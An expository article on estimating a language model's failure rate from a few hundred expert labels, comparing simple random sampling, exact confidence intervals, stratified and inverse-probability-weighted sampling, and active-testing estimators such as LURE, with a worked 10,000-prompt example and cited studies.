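# Estimating an LLM's failure rate from a limited number of labelled prompts: active and stratified sampling compared with random sampling

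## Estimating a failure rate from a few labelled prompts

The failure rate of a large language model (LLM) is the share of prompts on which its response breaks some standard, for instance by giving a wrong dose or citing a court case that does not exist. Evaluators can collect thousands of prompts and have a model answer them for very little money. Deciding whether each answer failed usually takes a competent person, and few organisations can pay one to read everything. Evaluators therefore have only a small number of answers judged, perhaps a couple of hundred, and must decide which prompts to choose and how to estimate the failure rate for the whole collection from those verdicts.

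### Pool, labels and budget

The *pool* is a fixed set of N prompts, each stored with the model's response. For prompt i, let yᵢ be 1 if the response fails and 0 if it passes. Failure is binary, so a half-right answer has to fall on one side, and the evaluator should settle where the line runs before drawing any sample. The failure rate p is then the average of the y's over the pool:

p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

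A *label* is a trusted verdict on one of these y's, usually a human's. The *labelling budget* n is the number of labels the evaluator can afford. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same setup, with a frozen model, N unlabelled inputs and money for fewer than N labels. It allows any measure of loss, of which pass/fail is the simplest.

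Most of the arithmetic uses one example. A model fails on 500 of the 10,000 prompts in a pool, so its failure rate p is 5%. The evaluator does not know p and can get 200 prompts labelled.

### Why labels cost more than responses

In medicine, labelling a response can cost far more than generating it. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted a set of health consultations to Japanese practice and had physicians revise the grading criteria and grade a model's response to each consultation. The physicians were paid about 860,000 yen for 80 consultations, or roughly 11,000 yen per consultation, each planned to take an hour of physician time. Much of that hour went into the criteria, so the figure overstates the cost of grading alone. By comparison, generating all of the study's responses from five commercial models, more than 1,700 in total, cost $16.30, or about a cent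 each.

Legal work is a better guide to the cost of the verdict alone. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgments of LLM-written legal work from 51 lawyers, who spent about 242 hours on them. Scoring one response against a list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes. At that pace, the 200 labels in the running example would take about 16 hours, and labelling all 10,000 responses would take about 790. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited them. The 200 labels would therefore cost between $2,000 and $16,000, and labelling the whole pool would cost between $99,000 and $790,000.

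Five minutes is also quick for expert grading. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work products, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that researchers in this field usually assume labelling accounts for most of the cost and ignore other costs. That assumption fits the medical case well, but it fits less well when generating each response also takes a lot of compute. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the compute spent on each input is rising along with the need for expert graders.

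A trusted label can still be wrong. When two physicians in the Japanese project independently judged the same response against the same criteria, they agreed on 75.6% of the items, and a further review had to settle the rest. The standard formulas for sampling error account for the uncertainty from leaving prompts unlabelled, but not for errors in the labels.

### The random-sample estimate and its error

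The most basic approach is *simple random sampling*, which means drawing n prompts so that every set of n prompts is equally likely, labelling them, and reporting the share on which the model failed.

p̂ = failures among the labelled prompts / n

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists this as the "standard estimator". If 12 of the 200 labelled responses fail, the estimate is 6%. Another sample of 200 from the same pool might contain 8 failures, for an estimate of 4%.

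To say how good a method is, imagine repeating the whole draw many times. The *bias* is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the true rate. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the *standard error*, which has the convenience of being in the same units as the rate. *Mean squared error* is the average squared gap between estimate and truth, and it splits exactly into the two parts:

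mean squared error = bias² + variance

A simple random sample has no bias, because every prompt has the same chance of selection (here 200 in 10,000, or 2%). For the variance, start with a single prompt drawn at random. Its y is 0 or 1, so y² equals y, and the variance of y is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides that by n, which gives

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In the running example, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.54 percentage points. The sample contains 10 failures on average, and roughly 95% of samples of this size give an estimate between 2% and 8%. That is a wide range for deciding whether to ship the model. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes 800 labels.

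The evaluator does not know p and has to use p̂ in the formula instead, so an estimate that is too low by chance also comes with a standard error that is too small. For example, a draw with 6 failures gives an estimate of 3% with a standard error of 1.2 points. The formula also assumes independent draws, but an evaluator normally labels each prompt at most once. The exact formula for this case multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is 0.99 here and reduces the standard error at the true p to 1.53 points.

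Mean squared error lets an evaluator compare a noisy unbiased method with a steady biased one. Suppose a *judge model*, a model that automatically scores another model's responses, marks all 10,000 responses and the evaluator uses no human labels. The estimate then has no sampling error, but the judge's mistakes can bias it. If the judge flags 6% of the pool, the mean squared error is 1 (in squared percentage points), which is lower than the random sample's 2.4. If it flags 7%, the mean squared error is 4, and the 200 human labels are the better choice. Without any human labels, the evaluator can't tell which case applies.

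### What a risk score adds

Evaluators often know something about the prompts before labelling any of them. A *risk score* is any number available in advance that is meant to predict failure, such as a judge model's rating or the amount of disagreement among a cheaper model's answers to the prompt.

In the running example, the risk score separates 1,000 prompts that fail 32% of the time from 9,000 that fail 2% of the time. The first group contains 320 failures and the second 180, so a tenth of the pool holds 64% of the failures. A simple random sample doesn't use the risk score, so on average 20 of its 200 labels go to the risky group and 180 to the rest.

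Using all 200 labels on the risky group works well for finding failures to fix, because it turns up about 64 of them instead of 10. But it gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Around 32% of the sample will be failures, more than six times the true rate, and the mean squared error is about 740, compared with 2.4 for the random sample. Nearly all of that error is bias, so adding more labels from the risky group hardly reduces it.

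### Active learning and active testing

Choosing which items to label is an old idea in machine learning, but it has mostly been used to train models, as in *active learning*, rather than to estimate their failure rates. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes the typical loop: train a model, let it pick items from an unlabelled pool, have people annotate them, retrain, and repeat. Probably the simplest and most common rule is to pick the items the model is least certain about.

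*Active testing* means choosing which items to label in order to measure a fixed model. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues credit Nguyen and colleagues (2018) with raising the idea for the special case of noisy labels that need vetting. Kossen and colleagues set out a more general framework and argue that evaluators cannot simply reuse the rules of active learning. The most obvious problem, as in the risky-group example, is that items that confuse a model tend to be harder than average, so the raw error on them overstates the error on the pool.

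That bias matters much less in training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that it can even have a regularising effect, helping a large neural network trained on relatively little data do well on new data. An evaluator gets no such benefit from a biased estimate.

Active learning and failure-rate estimation also differ in which kind of uncertainty should guide the choice of prompts to label. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more, while some comes from noise in the task. Active-learning rules tend to favour items with reducible uncertainty, because a model can't learn anything from noise. But a model's errors on noisy items still count towards its failure rate. Kossen and colleagues tested mutual information, a popular active-learning rule that targets reducible uncertainty, on an image-classification model. It gave worse estimates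 of the model's loss than a simple rule based on total uncertainty. They made this comparison with only one model on one dataset, but the result is what one would expect from this reasoning.

The same confusion can arise with test sets that nobody used for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on "Production Benchmarks", which the company built around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a set is good for tracking progress, since easy cases would leave no room to improve. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and a reader who missed this warning could greatly overestimate how often the model fails.

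### Three quantities that go by the name of failure rate

The *rate on the pool* is the share of these 10,000 stored responses that fail. It is a fixed number, and an evaluator with correct labels for all 10,000 would know it exactly. Liu and colleagues estimate this rate because nobody knows the full distribution that the pool came from.

The *rate on future traffic* is the share of responses that will fail when people send new prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's work, makes this distinction for benchmarks, using "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for the wider universe of similar ones. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because the second comparison also includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be selected for the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars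 to Evals* (2024) adopts the wider target and treats an evaluation's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population.

With 200 labels, it matters very little whether we estimate the failure rate for the pool or for the traffic, if the pool is itself a random sample of the traffic. The standard error is 1.53 points for the pool and 1.54 for the traffic. With all 10,000 labels, it would be zero for the pool but still 0.22 points for the traffic. The larger danger is that the pool was never a random sample of the traffic, or that the traffic has changed since. Then the two rates can differ by any amount, and a standard error computed from the labels doesn't measure that difference.

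The *chance of failure on a single prompt* is another separate quantity. LLMs usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next. The pool stores only one response per prompt. A pool rate of 5% could therefore come from 500 prompts that fail every time, or from 10,000 prompts that each fail one time in twenty, and you can't tell which from a single round of labels. NIST gives an example from two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question about simple tables, but less consistent on questions about logical fallacies.

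Learning how often an individual prompt fails requires repeated responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) first labels five responses to each prompt as pass or fail, then tries to predict which prompts will show failures only when more responses are sampled. Five responses are few for this purpose, because a prompt that fails one time in ten will pass all five attempts 59% of the time. Repeated labels also give little information about the rest of the pool, so an evaluator with 200 labels who wants the pool's failure rate is normally better off labelling 200 different prompts.

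### Which 200 prompts to label

These methods all estimate the failure rate on the pool, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on information available before labelling. Simple random sampling ignores the risk score, so its estimate stays unbiased however bad the score is. Reweighted sampling, which Berrada and colleagues apply to LLMs, draws likely failures more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. Stratifying by predicted difficulty divides the pool into groups, or *strata*, by risk score and sets how many labels each group gets. Liu and colleagues do this with scores from a *surrogate model*, a second and usually cheaper model. Density-based stratification uses how closely prompts are packed in an embedding space, a numerical map that places prompts with similar content near each other. The last approach scores every prompt automatically and uses the few human labels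 to correct those scores. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with deliberately choosing which prompts to label.

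## The case for simple random sampling

To draw a simple random sample, an evaluator needs only a list of the prompts and a random number generator. The evaluator shuffles the 10,000 prompts and labels the first 200. If money for another 100 labels turns up later, the evaluator carries on down the same list, and the 300 labels again form a simple random sample. (The decision to continue should not depend on how the first 200 turned out.)

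### No predictor to go wrong

Methods that look for failures involve more choices than simple random sampling. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes DeepEST, which seeks out a neural network's mistakes while estimating its accuracy. The user has to choose a risk score, a threshold above which the score counts as suspicious, and how often to follow the score instead of drawing at random. Guerriero and colleagues followed it 80% of the time.

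They also explain how the scores can mislead. A classifier's confidence is a good guide only if its training suits the inputs it receives in use. Distance from the training data misleads when an input closely resembles the training examples but has a different correct label. Neither flaw affects simple random sampling, because it doesn't use the scores to choose inputs.

Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, give an example of active testing going wrong on a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5%. Between 60 and 100 labels, the average active-testing estimate drifted above the true accuracy. The root mean squared error stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points from 10 to 100 labels because falling variance offset the growing bias.

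That is still better than a random sample of 100, which has an error of 4.6 points according to the formula. But the random sample's error shrinks as labels are added. If the active-testing error stayed flat, random sampling would become more accurate at around 170 labels. This result comes from only one classifier on one dataset, so it doesn't show that active testing usually drifts.

### How an exact interval works

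The usual way to put error bars on p̂ is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. With 10 failures in 200 labels, this *Wald interval* runs from 2.0% to 8.0%. It relies on the estimates following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few failures.

The test of an interval method is its *coverage*, which is how often its intervals contain the true rate. In the running example, the 95% Wald interval has coverage of only about 93%. Most of the misses understate the failure rate, because about 6% of samples contain five or fewer failures, and each of these gives an interval entirely below the true 5%.

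Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found coverage of 92.5% in simulated evaluations with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warn that common textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe can't be trusted.

An *exact interval* checks every possible failure rate against the sample instead of using the bell curve. Suppose 10 of the 200 labelled responses fail. If the true rate were 12%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer failures would be under 0.2%, so the evaluator rules out 12%. If it were 7%, the chance would be about 17%, so 7% stays in the interval. The interval contains every rate at which the chance of 10 or fewer failures and the chance of 10 or more are both above 2.5%. Here it runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

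This construction, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is guaranteed to contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. It misses only when the sample has unusually few or unusually many failures for that rate, and each of those happens at most 2.5% of the time.

The calculation above uses the binomial distribution, which treats the draws as independent. For a finite pool, the evaluator can instead check every possible number of failures M, from 0 to N. If M prompts in the pool fail, the chance that a sample of n contains exactly x of them is

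P(X = x) = C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. The upper end of the interval is the largest M for which the chance of x or fewer failures is above 2.5%, and the lower end is the smallest M for which the chance of x or more is above 2.5%.

*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a somewhat tighter version with the same guarantee. For a pool of 500 and a sample of 100 with 5 failures, its interval runs from 12 to 52 failures in the pool, or 2.4% to 10.4%, compared with 1.6% to 11.3% for the binomial interval. Most of the improvement comes from having labelled a fifth of the pool. In the running example, where only 2% is labelled, switching to the hypergeometric moves the ends of the interval by a few hundredths of a percentage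 point.

The hypergeometric calculation also doesn't require the prompts to be unrelated. The formula still holds for the pool even if one user wrote 300 of the prompts on the same subject, because the only randomness is in which prompts are drawn. Estimating the rate on future traffic is harder, because that user's prompts partly repeat one another. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that accurate intervals for such data need two adjustments, one for the smaller effective number of texts and one for the degrees of freedom.

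The drawback of an exact interval is its width. The *Wilson interval*, a better approximation than Wald's, runs from 2.7% to 9.0% in the running example. This is about a third of a percentage point narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, and matching it with Clopper–Pearson would take roughly 20 more labels. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for the extra width and for the extra sample size needed to offset it.

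Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for this reason, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for pass/fail data. It is sensible for routine reporting, but for a release decision, guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra third of a point. Estimates from a sample that over-represents some prompts have no equally simple exact interval and usually rely on large-sample approximations.

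### How many labels a given precision takes

Turning the standard-error formula around gives the number of labels needed for a margin of error e at 95% confidence:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

At a 5% failure rate, a margin of plus or minus 1 point takes about 1,825 labels. This assumes a very large pool. In a small one, the labelled prompts make up a noticeable share of the total, and no sampling uncertainty remains about them. The *finite-pool correction* reduces the number to

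n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

or about 1,540 for a pool of 10,000.

| Margin of error | Labels, very large pool | Labels, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 203 | 199 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 436 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 1,543 |
| ±0.5 points | 7,299 | 4,220 |

At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, reducing the error in the estimated failure rate to 1 percentage point would take around 120 hours of labelling. The 200 labels that give an error of about 3 points would take 16 hours.

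These numbers depend on p, which is unknown. If the true rate were 10%, a margin of 1 point would take about 2,570 labels from the same pool. Planning for the highest plausible failure rate is safer, as is first labelling a small random batch to get a rough estimate of p.

### When no labelled response fails

When a sample contains no failures, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. Random sampling still allows a useful upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n randomly sampled prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the *rule of three*.

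If all 200 labelled prompts pass, the bound is 1.5%, so up to about 150 prompts in the pool could still fail. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 passes in a row, and 0.1% takes 3,000, which is one reason rare failures are hard to measure. This bound is one-sided, and the two-sided exact interval for the same result goes up to 1.8% because it leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail.

When a side effect never appears in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it before interpreting the zero. The same applies to LLM evaluation. If labellers don't check whether a cited court case exists, 200 passes provide very little evidence about invented citations.

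### Using the same labels again

Evaluators usually have more than one question. After measuring how often the model gives a wrong dose, they may want to know how often it leaves out a warning, how it does for Spanish-speaking users, or whether a newer model is better. Simple random sampling gives every prompt the same 2% chance of selection, so the unweighted share in the sample is an unbiased estimate for any of these measures.

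If the definition of failure changes, someone may still have to reread the 200 responses, unless the labellers recorded enough detail the first time. Estimating the failure rate for a subgroup of users requires no new labels, but fewer of the existing labels apply. If Spanish speakers wrote 2,000 of the prompts, about 40 of those will be in the sample, and they are a random sample of the prompts Spanish speakers wrote. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If none of the 40 fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for Spanish speakers is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

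An evaluator can reuse a simple random sample of prompts to test a second model, although the second model's responses need new labels. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt removes much of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others. A sample chosen for the first model's likely failures may be a poor fit for the second, which may fail on different prompts.

An evaluator can also use a tilted sample to answer new questions, but only if they have kept every prompt's *inclusion probability*, its chance of being sampled. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each labelled result by that probability. In the running example, suppose 54 labels go to the 1,000 high-risk prompts and 146 to the other 9,000, the split that minimises the sampling error of the estimated failure rate. Each labelled high-risk prompt then represents 18.5 prompts in the pool, and each other labelled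 prompt represents 61.6.

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted labels can move it a lot. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of random labels that would give the same precision for a metric unrelated to the weights. For the 54/146 split, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 573,000, so n_eff is 10,000²/573,000, or about 174.

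| Labels from high-risk group / rest | Weight per label | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 180 (average random draw) | 50 / 50 | 200 |
| 54 / 146 | 18.5 / 61.6 | 174 |
| 128 / 72 | 7.8 / 125 | 88 |

Suppose the new question is what share of responses are too long, and the answer is 20% in both groups. The standard error would be 2.8 percentage points with the random sample, 3.0 with the 54/146 split and 4.3 with the 128/72 split. The mild tilt adds little error, but the strong one makes the estimate only as precise as one from a random sample less than half the size.

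The 128/72 split gives each group labels in proportion to its expected number of failures. The resulting estimate of the failure rate has a standard error of 1.54 points, the same as from labelling 200 randomly chosen prompts, so this split doesn't improve the original estimate either.

Spencer (2000) points out in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that if the new metric is unrelated to the selection, the unweighted estimate does at least as well as the weighted one. But an evaluator who drops the weights has to know that the metric is unrelated. If 30% of high-risk responses and 20% of the rest were too long, the true rate would be 21%, but the unweighted sample of 128 high-risk and 72 other responses would give 26.4% on average.

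Kish's number also shouldn't be used to judge a tilted sample on the metric the sample was designed to estimate. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns against using it when the weights are deliberately related to what is being measured. For the original failure rate, the 54/146 split gives a more precise estimate than 200 random labels would.

### Where most of the labels go

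The main objection to random sampling is that most of the budget goes to confirming successes. In the running example, about 190 of the 200 verdicts are passes, so the lawyers spend 15 of the 16 hours reading acceptable work. At their rates, each of the 10 failures found costs between $200 and $1,600.

Guerriero and colleagues call many of the tests in a representative sample "useless" because they reveal no failures and only make the estimate more precise. With the same number of labels, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods, with estimates of similar precision. This is a strong argument if the evaluator also wants to find failures to fix, but it matters less if the only goal is to estimate the failure rate, since that requires passes as well as failures.

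Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, call random sampling "inefficient". By sampling separately from groups of similar items, they cut the variance of the estimate by more than 65% in several cases. A similar gain is possible in the running example. Random sampling gives about 180 labels to low-risk prompts, and about 176 of those are passes, much as expected from their risk scores. Only about 20 labels go to the high-risk prompts, whose results are much harder to predict.

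## The case for labelling likely failures more often and reweighting

Spending all 200 labels on high-risk prompts gives an estimate of about 32% instead of 5%, and weighting the results afterwards doesn't fix this. Each of the 1,000 high-risk prompts had a 20% chance of selection, so each of the 64 or so failures in the sample counts as five in the pool. The weighted estimate is therefore about 320 failures, or a rate of 3.2%. No weighting can account for the other 180 failures, because they are in prompts that had no chance of selection. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* shows that, in general, the estimate is too low by the total loss on the excluded items divided by the size of the pool, which is 1.8 percentage points here.

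Every prompt needs some chance of being selected, but the evaluator can give likely failures a larger chance than the rest.

### How weighting removes the bias

Inverse-probability weighting then removes the bias. If the evaluator labels 100 prompts from each group, the sample will contain about 32 high-risk failures and 2 others, for an unweighted average of 17%. With weights of 10 for the high-risk prompts and 90 for the rest, the 32 failures represent 320 in the pool and the other 2 represent 180, so the estimate is 5%.

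Writing πᵢ for the inclusion probability of prompt i, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled prompts

This estimate is unbiased because prompt i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and its label is then weighted by 1/πᵢ, so on average it contributes yᵢ. A bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities.

The method comes from survey statistics. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz had published a version in 1943 for draws with replacement, where the same prompt can come up twice. If each draw picks prompt i with probability qᵢ, their estimate is

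p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of yᵢ/(N qᵢ) over the n draws

Here N qᵢ is the prompt's chance of selection divided by its chance under purely random sampling. A failure on a prompt that was four times as likely to be selected as under random sampling therefore counts as a quarter of a failure.

### LURE, for prompts labelled one at a time

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate requires each prompt's overall chance of being sampled, which is hard to calculate if the evaluator labels prompts one by one and uses each verdict to help choose the next. After three failures on dosage questions, for example, the evaluator might reasonably raise the risk scores of the remaining dosage questions. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* introduced the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) for this kind of sequential selection, originally for training. A few months later, Kossen and colleagues used it for testing.

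After m − 1 labels, the evaluator knows how many of those prompts failed and only has to estimate the failures among the rest. To do this, the evaluator draws the next prompt and divides its verdict (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) by the probability of selecting it from the remaining prompts. Adding the known failures gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of failures in the pool. Each draw produces one such estimate, and the evaluator can average all n of them.

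That plain average has an odd side effect, which is that early labels count for more than late ones. With 200 completely random draws from a pool of 500, the first label would have a weight of 1.40 and the last a weight of 0.60, although nothing distinguishes them. LURE rebalances the draws so that the expected weight is 1 at every position, which usually lowers the variance too. The estimate is the average of v_m × y_m over the n labels, where y_m is the verdict on the m-th prompt labelled and

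v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ]

At the m-th draw there are N − m + 1 prompts left, so a random draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The first term in the brackets is this probability divided by the actual probability, q_m. If the draw was random, the ratio is 1, the brackets are zero and the weight is 1. If the prompt was more likely to be picked than in a random draw, its weight is below 1.

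The factor (N − n)/(N − m) adjusts for how much of the pool the evaluator labels. In the running example it stays between 0.98 and 1, so it has little effect. As n approaches N, it shrinks towards zero for nearly all the draws, so the weights approach 1 and the estimate approaches the plain average over the whole pool, which needs no correction once every prompt is labelled.

If high-risk prompts are four times as likely to be drawn as the others, LURE weights them by about a third and the others by about 1.3.

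The selection probabilities can depend on every earlier verdict, but each remaining prompt must keep some chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues set the minimum at a fifth of the random-draw probability, and Berrada and colleagues set it at a tenth. The minimum also limits the weights, but only loosely. With a minimum of a tenth, a single failure can have a weight of around 10. With 200 labels, that adds 5 percentage points to the estimate, as much as the true rate.

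### The best selection probabilities

If the evaluator already knew which prompts failed, it would be best to draw only those. Each weighted failure would then equal the true failure rate, so one label would be enough. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* proves that, for any non-negative loss, drawing in proportion to the true loss gives an estimate with no error.

The true losses aren't known in advance, so Kossen and colleagues replace them with expected losses. For pass/fail, the expected loss of prompt i is its predicted chance of failure, pᵢ, so their rule draws prompts in proportion to pᵢ. When the goal is to estimate a failure rate, this substitution removes the whole benefit of labelling likely failures more often.

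To see why, take draws with replacement and suppose the predictions are accurate, so that 2% of the prompts with a score of 2% really do fail. The variance of the estimate is V/n, where

V = (1/N²) × the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the pool − p²

Under the proportional rule, qᵢ = pᵢ/(Np), so every term pᵢ/qᵢ equals Np. With N such terms, V = p − p² = p(1 − p), which is the variance of random sampling. This holds however well the risk score separates the failures, provided every prompt has some chance of failing.

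In the running example, this rule produces the 128/72 split. The estimate for the high-risk group becomes very precise. But the other 72 labels include only 1.4 failures on average, and each failure adds 1.25 percentage points to the overall estimate, so the result depends mostly on whether those labels happen to include zero, one, two or three failures.

Finding the best rule means making the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ as small as possible while the qᵢ still add up to 1. Raising qᵢ slightly reduces the sum at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². If that rate were higher for one prompt than for another, moving some probability across would help, so at the best allocation it is the same for all prompts. Then qᵢ² is proportional to pᵢ, and

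qᵢ ∝ √pᵢ

The square root of 32% is four times the square root of 2%, so a high-risk prompt should be four times as likely to be drawn as any other prompt. Of the 200 labels, about 62 go to the high-risk group and 138 to the rest. The standard error falls to 1.25 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 304 labels to reach the same standard error.

| Selection rule | Labels, high-risk / rest | Standard error, accurate scores | Standard error, low-risk prompts scored at 0.1% |
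|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 / 180 | 1.54 points | 1.54 points |
| Proportional to √pᵢ | 62 / 138 | 1.25 points | 1.59 points |
| Proportional to pᵢ | 128 / 72 | 1.54 points | 5.4 points |

The last column shows the results when the risk score is overconfident and predicts a 0.1% failure rate for the 9,000 low-risk prompts, although 2% of them actually fail. The square-root rule becomes slightly worse than random sampling. The proportional rule becomes much worse because it assigns only five or six of the 200 labels to a group containing 180 failures. Giving every prompt at least a fifth of its random-draw probability would reduce the proportional rule's error from 5.4 points to about 2.3, which is still worse than random sampling. The square-root rule is therefore the better choice even, and perhaps especially, for someone who doubts the predictions.

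With the square-root rule and accurate scores, V simplifies to (the average of √pᵢ)² − p². The gain depends on how uneven the predictions are. There is no gain if every prompt has the same 5% chance of failing. If a sharper score placed 400 of the 500 failures in a group of 500 prompts, the standard error would be 0.94 percentage points, and the 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 536 random ones.

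### Tests on real failure rates

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived a close relative of the square-root rule. Their estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps it between 0 and 100% but introduces a small bias that fades as labels are added. For this version, the best probabilities are proportional to

√( (1 − 2p) pᵢ + p² )

At low failure rates, this is close to √pᵢ. In the running example, it makes high-risk prompts 3.8 times as likely to be drawn and gives a standard error of about 1.29 points. At a failure rate of 50%, it becomes random sampling. The formula contains p, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so Sawade and colleagues substitute the model's own estimate of its error rate.

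They measured plain error rates of 2% to 3%, so their experiments match the running example well in that respect. They trained a spam filter on older emails and tested it on newer ones. They also trained classifiers on one dataset to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9, and tested them on another. In all three cases, active sampling gave more accurate estimates than random sampling. For the spam filter, labelling 70 actively chosen emails worked about as well as labelling 200 random ones.

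In the same experiments, when Sawade and colleagues replaced the classifier with naive Bayes, a simple method known for extreme overconfidence, random sampling gave better estimates than their selection rule. Naive Bayes gave some wrong labels a probability close to 1, and the rule rarely picked those items.

All of these classifiers produced a probability that their prediction was wrong. An LLM that writes a paragraph of medical advice doesn't produce one for its answer, so the evaluator has to get it from another source.

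Kossen and colleagues argue that the risk scores should come from a surrogate, a different model from the target being evaluated. If the target supplies its own scores, a confident mistake gets the same low score as a confident correct answer. They trained an image classifier on only 250 pictures of clothing, and using its own uncertainty to choose which images to label gave worse estimates of its loss than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It needed less compute than the neural-network surrogates they tried, but it made different mistakes from the target.

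They needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets and about half as many on the hardest, CIFAR-100, when they used full-sized training sets and a group of similar networks as the surrogate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues later found that random sampling beat LURE on CIFAR-100 and on another dataset with 200 classes. They think this happened because their surrogate tracked the losses poorly. Together, the two results suggest that the quality of the surrogate matters more than the estimator.

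Kossen and colleagues also reported savings when they estimated accuracy using the rule proportional to pᵢ, which seems to contradict the calculation above. Two differences in their set-up probably helped. First, their pools had only 1,000 images, so labelling a few hundred could reveal a large share of all the errors, and LURE treats the errors already found as known. Second, the floor on the probabilities shifted some labels back to the images that looked safe. An evaluator with 200 labels and a pool of 10,000 can't count on the first advantage.

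### Why the expected-loss rule can work for log loss

Most of the evidence on active testing is about log loss, not the failure rate. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80%, and 1.61 if it was 20%. Unlike a pass/fail verdict, log loss is almost never zero, and it is lower for a confident correct answer than for a hesitant one.

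For a general loss, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues sample prompts in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. For pass/fail, this becomes √pᵢ, because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. For log loss, the square root can be quite close to the expected loss itself.

Suppose the target model assigns 80% probability to its preferred answer on each of two questions. The surrogate estimates a 98% probability that the answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. How much more often should the evaluator draw the second question?

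| Quantity to estimate | Proportional to expected loss | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 6.3 times | 5.0 times |
| Failure rate | 49 times | 7.0 times |

For estimating log loss, the expected-loss rule favours likely failures only slightly too much, because even the safe question has a loss of at least 0.22 and so keeps a reasonable chance of selection. For estimating the failure rate, the same rule gives the safe question almost no chance of selection. A paper can therefore report real savings from this rule on log loss, even though the rule is a poor choice for estimating a failure rate.

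The advantage weakens when the target model is very confident. If it assigns its answers a probability of 98% or 99%, most of its log losses are close to zero and a few are very large, so they are distributed much like pass/fail scores.

### Active testing on LLMs

Earlier versions of this method retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. To make the method practical for LLMs, Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, a technique called *in-context learning*, and then left the surrogate unchanged. The surrogate makes one pass over the pool, and the evaluator draws prompts in proportion to the expected log loss, which is highest where the surrogate and the target disagree.

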